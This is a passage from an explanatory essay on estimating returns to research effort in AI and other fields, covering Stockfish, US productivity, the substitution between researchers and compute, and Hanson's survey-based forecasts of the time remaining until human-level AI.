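Erdil and colleagues then checked whether including effort improved the model's fit by comparing it with a version in which λ was fixed at zero. If testing had no effect on progress, a result at least this strong would turn up about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). They also fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the data and used each to predict the rest. The version with effort assigned the later results about 16 times as much probability. This advantage is real but modest for such a rich dataset, and the researchers say that extra controls or a different model could overturn it.

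One reason for the caution is that efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The Jones equation would not have predicted this jump, so Erdil and colleagues let the random part of their model include sudden upward leaps as well as small fluctuations. Leaps as big as the one in 2020 were still rare when they simulated the fitted model. They set the cut-off at 80 per cent of the data so that the first part would include the jump. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would mostly have tested which version happened to allow for more surprises.

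### What the ratio gets wrong

Over the same period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the growth-rate ratio is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted *r* of 0.825. With an *r* of 2.4, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes 10<sup>1 ÷ 2.4</sup>, or 2.6, times as much effort. With the fitted *r*, it takes 10<sup>1 ÷ 0.825</sup>, or about 16, times as much. Changing the fitted *r* by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 11 to 30 times.

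The two figures differ because Stockfish was not growing at its long-run rate. If effort grows by 23 per cent a year and *r* is 0.825, efficiency should eventually grow by about 19 per cent a year. It was growing by 55. Working through the Jones equation from that starting point, with effort still growing by 23 per cent a year, gives the following path (treating both figures as continuous rates):

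| | Years needed | Growth in effort over those years |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold gain | 5.8 | 3.8× |
| Second tenfold gain | 8.8 | 7.6× |
| Third tenfold gain | 10.8 | 12× |
| Each tenfold gain in the long run | 12.2 | 16× |
| Every tenfold gain, using the ratio of 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.6× |

The 16-fold figure describes the effort eventually required, and the first gain takes much less. The ratio underestimates the time to that first gain by about a year and a half. For all three gains, it forecasts a total of 13 years, while the full equation gives 25. The ratio works reasonably well for a milestone a few years away in a field that has grown steadily, but poorly for anything distant.

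### Productivity in the United States

The US economy is closer to the imaginary field where everything doubles together. Besides Moore's law, Bloom and his colleagues studied American *total factor productivity*, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Economists often use it as a measure of technology.

From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives a growth-rate ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, for an *r* of 0.32. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data without assuming a value for λ and got an *r* of about 0.25. With an *r* of 0.25, doubling productivity takes 16 times as many researchers.

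These estimates agree well enough, but it is less clear that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. Using the test they applied to Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress.

The cause is the correlation between the two series, which is 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ². Here that is

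67 years × (1 − 0.974²) = 3.4

The 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations, so the estimates of the two exponents are imprecise. λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. If λ is positive, the estimate of their ratio, *r*, is much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.056.

### The dispute over what to count

According to Erdil and colleagues, Alexey Guzey and others argued in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and his colleagues don't survive reasonable changes to their measure of research effort, especially in the case of Moore's law. For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the wages of men with at least four years of college. It is not obvious that this investment is what raises productivity, and a college graduate in 1949 was a different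 sort of worker from one in 2015. A good fit to the productivity data would have been some defence of the measure, but it didn't fit well, and Erdil and colleagues think this strengthens the critics' case.

Measures of output are also uncertain, because nobody observes total factor productivity directly. The underlying data for the United States are comparatively uncontroversial. For China, one study found productivity growth of 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004, while another dataset, which uses a different estimate of the size of the economy in 1978, gives growth of around zero. Dividing each figure by the same growth in effort would give a clearly positive *r* for the first and an *r* of around zero for the second.

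These results are compatible with research effort speeding up progress. A test with about three effective observations would miss most real effects, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence that effort has no effect. The best estimate of λ is well above zero, and 94 of the 100 resamplings gave a positive value. If λ were truly zero, the United States could have kept its researcher numbers at the 1948 level and had the same productivity growth. Hardly anyone believes this, and the equivalent claim about AI is even harder to believe. Chan and colleagues expect that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. In chess, where effort and efficiency did move separately, effort had a detectable effect.

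These are decent reasons, but most of them don't come from the productivity data. A forecaster who relies on an *r* estimated from two smooth upward curves is assuming that effort matters, and should state that assumption.

### Four fields of software

Most fields have no records comparable to Stockfish's. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average doubling time for each field's progress, over a period of 4 to 21 years. The fields were computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once; and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources. They measured effort by counting the different people who had published papers on each subject.

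One number can't determine three unknowns, so they used a Bayesian method. It starts with a very wide range of possible values and narrows the range according to how well each value fits the data. Before seeing any data, their 90 per cent range for *r* ran from 0.03 to 37.5. Afterwards it was much narrower:

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median *r* | 90 per cent interval | Growth-rate ratio | Effort for a tenfold gain, at the median |
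|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 | 5× |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 | 4.3× |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 | 1.9× |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 | 8.5× |

The intervals are still very wide. In linear programming, a tenfold gain would take about twice the effort at the top of the interval and 12,000 times the effort at the bottom. The medians also depend on the starting assumptions, because the researchers assumed that steady growth in both effort and efficiency was typical. This helps explain why the medians are so close to the growth-rate ratios. The table is therefore not evidence that the ratio works well in these fields and failed only in chess.

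All four medians are above 1, the value that matters in debates about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as above 1 but not significantly so. That is right for three of the fields, but the interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. This is the strongest result in the table, and it depends on a rough estimate of the doubling time. Erdil and colleagues relied on one sentence in a study of SAT solvers, which reported that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years (Moore's law) to get a doubling time of two years.

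The ratio also depends on the author count. It implies that the number of people publishing on SAT solvers grew by about 9 per cent a year, compared with almost 90 per cent in computer vision. If the number who actually improved the solvers grew by 18 per cent a year, the ratio would be about half as large. There is too little data to test one count against another.

### When progress attracts the effort

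The estimates so far are based on the assumption that effort drives progress. But researchers also move into fields that are progressing well, and this *reverse causation* can produce the same pattern in the data.

In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers make no difference to progress, though nobody knows this, and efficiency grows by 10 per cent a year. Then a lucky discovery from elsewhere lifts growth to 30 per cent for several years, and 200 more people join. Effort and the growth rate have both tripled, so the Jones equation, leaving β aside, gives a λ of 1, when the true value is 0. A forecaster using this estimate would wrongly expect tripling the field again to triple its growth again.

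The bias can also go the other way. Suppose chip companies hire however many engineers they need to keep Moore's law on schedule. Effort then rises because progress is getting harder, while growth stays the same. Someone looking only at the data might conclude that the extra engineers achieved nothing, although growth would have fallen without them.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their chess result could be wrong in either direction for this reason. Volunteers may well have offered Fishtest more computing time when Stockfish was improving quickly. The p-value of 0.004 doesn't rule this out, since it only measures how unlikely the pattern is to arise by chance.

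Economists usually address this problem with an *instrument*, something that changes effort and affects progress in no other way. If a university gave Fishtest a thousand idle computers for a year, for reasons unrelated to chess, comparing Stockfish's progress before, during and after would help show how strongly progress responds to effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and plausibly affected progress only through effort. They add that instruments usually make estimates noisier, so one would probably not have made the productivity result more conclusive.

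An easier check, though far from conclusive, is whether researchers arrived before or after progress sped up. They may have caused the speedup if they arrived before it, but probably didn't cause the first burst if they arrived afterwards. The check can mislead because people sometimes join a field when they correctly expect it to take off.

### Estimates since 2024

Newer work has concentrated on AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones from Forethought and from Ho and Whitfill:

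| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range | Effort for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6.8× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 6.2× |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.4× |
| Tadepalli | AI models at the leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 8.6× |

Tadepalli also lists a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who divided rates of progress in several fields by the growth of effort.

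The central values are closer together than the ranges suggest, but they are not independent. Including the one from Erdil and colleagues, there are now three estimates for computer vision, and at least two of them measure effort by counting paper authors. If author counts misrepresent the growth of research, both of those estimates are wrong for the same reason.

Tadepalli's own figure is a growth-rate ratio. The other AI estimates use training efficiency as the numerator, but Tadepalli relies mainly on *inference efficiency*, meaning how little computing a finished model needs to do a task. The main source is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gives growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies grew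 by 0.86, or 2.4-fold, so the ratio is 1.07. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research improves the two kinds of efficiency equally, so combining them could hide a difference.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, based on threefold growth in both efficiency and effort. This is close to the 1.07 from Tadepalli's figures partly by luck. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by their effort growth gives 0.84, and dividing their efficiency growth by Tadepalli's staff growth gives 1.28. The tenfold gain requires 16 times the effort at 0.84 and 6 times at 1.28.

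Both estimates assume that growth has been steady, which was not true for Stockfish. This may be less of a problem for AI because research has expanded so quickly. If λ in AI were the same as in chess and effort grew by 0.86 a year, about a third of any gap from the long-run rate would close each year, compared with 9 per cent for Stockfish. A few years of steady growth might then be enough for a fair estimate. However, Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested this kind of model mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. AI efficiency is growing many times faster, and the equation may not hold at that rate.

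### When r is not enough

For a forecast over the next year or two, λ often matters more than *r*, and estimates of λ vary much more than estimates of *r*. The estimate for the chess engine Stockfish is 0.39. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If a company suddenly doubles its research effort, efficiency grows 1.3 times as fast with the Stockfish λ and 2.6 times as fast with the AI average.

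In the four software fields, Erdil and colleagues found medians for λ between 1.26 and 2.14. A λ above 1 means that each extra researcher adds more than the last, which is hard to reconcile with people duplicating one another's work. Tadepalli rules this out by capping λ at 1. The high medians may reflect a lack of data more than how research works, since the 90 per cent interval for computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

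Modellers have little data, so they borrow estimates from other studies. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds the chess value to 0.4 and multiplies it by 0.35, because labour grows less than proportionally with spending. With the resulting value of 0.14, doubling the money spent on software research would make progress only 10 per cent faster. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as a figure for human labour, but Erdil and colleagues counted tests on a network of computers. A borrowed λ is therefore worth checking against what the original study counted.

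## Separating the contribution of researchers from that of computing power

If a company doubles its research staff but buys no more chips, the new researchers may spend much of their time waiting to use the existing ones. The returns to research, *r*, relate efficiency to research effort as a whole, so a forecaster who expects only the staff to grow also has to know how much the extra staff adds to that effort.

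Suppose a company's computers can manage 100 runs a month, and testing an idea takes one run and one month of a researcher's time. Increasing the staff from 100 researchers to 200 doesn't help, because the computers still limit the company to 100 ideas a month. Economists call such inputs perfect *complements*. Suppose instead that a researcher can always work out what a run would have found by thinking for an extra month. Researchers and computing are then perfect *substitutes*, and a researcher-month and a run each count as one unit of research. With 100 researchers and 100 runs, the company does 200 units a month, and hiring another 100 researchers raises the total to 300.

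Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. Economists describe its position with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (the same letter as the S-shaped curve earlier, but unrelated to it). It is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes, and 1 is the dividing line. The usual formula, for two inputs that start out equally important, is

effort = (½ × computing<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × staff<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1 ÷ ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

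At a σ of exactly 1 this becomes the square root of computing × staff, a case of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If computing stays fixed while staff grows, effort rises by these factors:

| σ | Twice the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

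Except in the extreme case of perfect complements, σ makes little difference to the effect of doubling research labour, but it matters a great deal if AI systems start to supply a hundred times as much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of σ = 0.83, where even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

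### What companies bought as computing got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will choose its mix of inputs so that

ln(computing ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

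If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much computing per researcher, and computing takes a larger share of its budget. With a σ of 0.5 it uses only 1.4 times as much, and the share falls.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations. They took headcounts from a business database and computing prices from the cost of renting AI chips. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The data on research computing were the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so they assumed that research computing was a third of training compute for every company in every year. The estimate given earlier, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute was outside final runs, implies a much higher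 fraction. An error in the fraction would not affect the result if the true fraction was constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but a fraction that drifted over the decade could distort the result.

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes computing and staff strong substitutes.

But models grew much larger over the same years. If researchers have to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best one, a given amount of compute allows fewer tests each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

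The same purchases can produce both answers, depending on whether the forecaster counts computing or experiments. Suppose a company's wages stay the same while the price of computing falls tenfold, and the company gives each researcher 100 times as much computing. A tenfold price change has led to a hundredfold change in quantity, so σ is 2. Suppose also that the company's largest training run has grown 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. A hundredfold price rise has led to only a tenfold cut in quantity, so σ is 0.5.

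Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| | σ, counting computing | σ, counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is a little generous, since 0.89 is just below 1, on the complements side.

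They also point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right input. This test is weaker than it looks because they assume research computing is a third of training compute, which puts the same series on both sides of the equation. That would disturb the estimate whichever input was right, and it helps explain why the experiments version fits so closely, with an R² of 0.98. The assumption also fixes the number of experiments that research computing allows at one third in every year, and they acknowledge that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

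So the data aren't enough to choose between the two versions. The choice depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over whether software progress could become self-reinforcing. The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

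Researchers removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total improvement at this scale was less than 100-fold.

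They then trained models of several sizes. Undoing most of the changes made since 2017 cost the transformer about the same factor at every size. The gap between transformers and LSTMs grew, from 7.9-fold at a loose accuracy target to 29-fold at a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
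|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

An influential 2020 rule recommended too little training text, a mistake that mattered more as models grew. Research in 2022 found that developers should instead increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

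With 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain over the period could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of Moore's law. Most of the measured progress therefore benefited developers who could afford large models.

The choice of baseline complicates dividing credit between researchers and computing power. With training budgets growing about fourfold a year, the advantage of a fixed transformer design over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. The same design shows no progress when measured against another transformer. A forecaster who credits the 63 per cent to researchers will wrongly expect it to continue after budgets stop growing.

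The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Few people have worked out how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. When the difference between the two slopes was raised or lowered by 25 per cent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could be due to better data, errors in the slopes or many small improvements they didn't count.

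Researchers might need large computers to benefit from an idea but not to find it. Gundlach and colleagues suspect they need them for both, because an important idea may look modest on a small model. That would favour counting experiments. But in their own tests the transformer was nearly eight times as efficient even at the loosest target, so a small experiment would have shown that it was better and only underestimated the margin. If that is typical, researchers can do a lot of their searching on small machines, though they would miss an idea that helps only at large scale.

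### Production functions for AI research

Other researchers have put labour and computing into a single equation, known as a *production function*. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk use a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = productivity × computing<sup>0.2</sup> × labour<sup>0.8</sup>

Computing is the total capacity of computers in the United States, after depreciation, and labour is the number of Americans employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. Both categories are far broader than AI. The six measures of output, each used separately, are AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, a language test, an image test, and an index that combines results on thousands of tasks.

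Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on income shares in the American research and development industry rather than estimating them from AI progress. Employees in that industry receive about 80 per cent of the value it adds, and in a competitive market that share should equal labour's exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average level of productivity. The resulting curves follow the six measures reasonably well over up to five decades, with R² values from 0.66 for the image test to 0.93 for patents.

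As before, when both inputs grow steadily, a good fit is weak evidence of how much each contributed. The fit also obscures how much faster the AI benchmarks grew. They doubled every two and a half to three years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, a change their computing series does not capture. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

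An earlier attempt used data on individual AI models. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected the computing cost and performance of 151 models for two computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated the skill of each research team from its members' publication records, using a neural network. Their equation gives computing, labour and existing knowledge separate exponents:

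new ideas = constant × computing<sup>β</sup> × labour<sup>γ</sup> × existing knowledge<sup>θ</sup>

(This β relates to computing and differs from the β in the Jones equation.) They concluded that a competitive research firm using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. Those fields spent about 6 per cent of their research money on equipment in 2020, so five times that share would be around 30 per cent.

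Computing has a larger share still at the leading AI companies. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put it at 59 to 75 per cent of research spending and use two thirds as their central value. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the three shares imply these effects on research output or effort:

| Source of the share | Computing's share | Doubling staff alone | Doubling computing alone |
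|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.2 | 1.74× | 1.15× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (approximate) | 0.3 | 1.62× | 1.23× |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | 1.26× | 1.59× |

The shares describe different activities, and research at a frontier company probably resembles the last row more than the first. For a forecast of modest changes, the choice of row matters more than σ does.

If only labour grows, Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by labour's share, which lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63. A tenfold gain in efficiency then eventually takes about 40 times the staff. With a labour share of 0.8, *r* would be 1.5 and the same gain would take less than five times the staff. Both calculations use a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes a σ of 1, so they can't help settle whether the inputs are substitutes.

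### What researchers say about the inputs

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, run in 2023 by the research project AI Impacts. The survey asked them to imagine halving five inputs: researcher effort, the decline in the cost of computing, work on making training datasets larger and more available, funding, and progress in algorithms. Their answers were fairly even across the five, which the organisers saw as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress.

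Respondents ranked the fall in computing costs first and researcher effort and algorithms last, but the ranking is hard to interpret because the hypothetical cuts are different sizes. Halving researcher effort reduces that input by a factor of two. But if the price of computing would otherwise fall 32-fold in a decade, halving that decline on a logarithmic scale means it falls only 5.7-fold, so by the end each dollar buys less than a fifth as much computing as it would have. Respondents could therefore rank computing first even if they thought the two inputs equally important. Progress in algorithms is also largely a product of the other inputs, so it doesn't really belong on the same list.

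In the survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2 per cent of participants said that unlimited computing would at least double the rate of progress. In the formula at the start of this section, unlimited computing exactly doubles effort when σ is 0.5. Any finite answer implies that researchers and computing are complements, because with a σ of 1 or more the gain from unlimited computing would have no limit.

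CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued. More also said they would prioritise talent if they had extra funding. Yet the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck once AI systems supplied abundant labour. They thought AI could get more out of limited computing power by designing better experiments or running smaller ones, and that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

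These answers are compatible. If two inputs are complements, people will complain about whichever is scarce, and if it becomes abundant, they will complain about the other. The answers about present work deserve the most trust, since researchers know what is holding up their own projects. Nobody has seen a decade with half the researchers, so estimates of what would happen are mostly guesses.

### Experiments that could settle it

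Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning researchers computing budgets at random, and also testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a small version of the second idea.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more experimental compute. This would directly measure how well staff and compute substitute for each other, but it is expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret because AI systems need chips to run and may be good at different parts of the work than humans are.

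Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Under the formula used here, the inputs are complements if the factors for the separate doublings multiply to less than the factor for doubling both, and substitutes if they multiply to more. A manager who answers 1.3, 1.4 and 2 is describing complements, because 1.3 × 1.4 is 1.82, which is less than 2. This test works even if researchers duplicate one another's work, because duplication affects both sides of the comparison in the same way.

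Few managers can guess precisely enough to estimate σ from the effects of doubling, however. With equally important inputs and no duplication, the product of the speedups from doubling each input alone would be 1.78 at a σ of 0.5 and 2.12 at a σ of 2, compared with 2 for doubling both. For tenfold increases, the products would be 3.3 and 19, compared with 10. Even rough guesses could reveal that difference, but managers have little experience of getting ten times the computing with the same staff.

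None of the trials at AI companies appears to have produced published results. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still list the trials and the survey of managers as data they would like to have. A month later, Tadepalli left bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

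## Estimating the distance left from the rate of progress so far

A forecaster who knows how strongly progress responds to effort also needs to know how much progress is left. For a chess program this is easy, because its rating and the world champion's are on the same scale. Human-level AI has no such scale, so some forecasters have asked specialists to judge the distance instead.

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking people who have worked in a subfield of AI for 20 years how far it has come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. Dividing 20 years by that share gives the total time from that starting point to human-level ability at a constant rate. He also asks whether progress has sped up.

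Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference founded by probability specialists in AI. Afterwards he guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, without noticeably accelerating. The few veterans he asked there roughly agreed. He concluded that if their answers were typical, human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

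Over the next five years he put the question to specialists he met at conferences and private events. These are most of their answers:

| Specialist and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | none | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
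| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
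| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

If a subfield has covered 10 per cent of the distance to human level in 20 years, then at the same rate the full distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 are left. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of these subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level. A broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most of them.

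Hanson prefers this question to asking for a date because people can answer it from experience. In an interview with AI Impacts, he said that researchers' 50-year forecasts deserve little trust because people are overconfident about abstract, distant things and their answers change with the wording, for instance if they are asked when most people will lose their jobs. He also tells respondents to judge the field as people defined it 20 years ago, because they might otherwise define it by whatever has worked since.

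### What growing effort does to the answer

Dividing the remaining distance by the average pace so far assumes that the pace stays constant. On that assumption, a field that covered 10 per cent of the distance in its first 20 years needs another 180. Suppose instead that progress is proportional to effort and effort doubles every decade. If the field used one unit of effort in the first decade and two in the second, those three units covered 10 per cent of the distance, and the rest requires 27 more. The next three decades supply 4, 8 and 16 units, or 28 in total, so the field would finish in about 30 years instead of 180.

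If effort grows smoothly, with a doubling time of D years, the formula is

total years = D × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + (2<sup>20 ÷ D</sup> − 1) ÷ share)

If research effort doubles every 10 years and a specialist estimates that the field has covered 10 per cent of the distance in the past 20 years, the whole distance takes 49.5 years, of which 29.5 are left. Lowering the specialist's estimate to 5 per cent adds about 10 years if effort keeps doubling, compared with 200 years at a constant pace.

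Even if effort stopped growing today, the wait would be 97 years. Dividing the remaining distance by the average pace of the past 20 years gives 180 years, but effort is now 1.85 times its average over that period.

Diminishing returns increase the time left. In the table below, "duplication" means that doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41 per cent (a λ of 0.5 in the Jones equation). "Harder work" means that each tenth of the distance takes 20 per cent more effort than the tenth before it.

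| | Years left, constant effort | Years left, effort doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|
| Progress proportional to effort | 180 | 30 |
| With duplication | 180 | 49 |
| With harder work | 500 | 43 |
| With both | 500 | 75 |

The problem with the 30-year forecast is that Hanson and the first people he asked noticed no acceleration. If progress were proportional to effort, and effort had doubled, the field would have advanced twice as far in the second decade as in the first. If effort was growing, diminishing returns must have cancelled out the growth. In that case the 180-year forecast is right, but only if effort keeps growing for that long.

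Critics of the method argue that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Computing used to become ten times cheaper about every 7.7 years. The median answer in Hanson's survey implies a wait of 372 years from 2020, and at the old rate computing would become 10<sup>48</sup> times cheaper in that time, which is past any physical limit. The critics don't believe that human-level AI needs nearly so large a drop. They think the specialists' sense of distance is misleading, and that most of a field's progress will seem to happen near the end. They point out that human brains are less than ten times the size of chimpanzees', yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90 per cent of the way to ours.

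Hanson accepts that progress depends on growth, and he has restated his forecast in doublings of the world economy. These take about 15 years each, so three centuries is 20 doublings. If the economy doubled every month, he would expect the same progress in 20 months. Twenty doublings is a factor of a million, which sounds far less absurd than 10<sup>48</sup>. The critics have the stronger argument if AI progress follows growth in computing, but Hanson's forecast of centuries is at least coherent if it follows the general growth of the economy.

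### Larger surveys

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI) extrapolates both sets of answers at a constant pace:

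| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their area | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

When Hanson saw the difference, he suggested looking only at people with 20 years' experience, as he had done. That raises the 2016 median from 36 years to 142, so experience explains a good part of the gap, but eight people are too few to tell whether it explains most of it.

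AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Newcomers may overrate what has happened since they arrived, or most of the progress may really be recent. Recent progress alone can produce a large gap between newcomers' and veterans' estimates. Suppose a field has covered 10 per cent of the way in 20 years, half of it in the last four. A veteran reports 10 per cent in 20 years, which implies another 180 years. Someone who arrived four years ago, when 95 per cent of the way was left, has seen the field cover 5 of those 95 points, which implies another 72 years. Both describe the history correctly. The newcomer's estimate is the better forecast if the recent pace continues, but not if it was a temporary burst.

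In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. If that acceleration continues, any forecast that assumes a constant pace will give a date that is too late.

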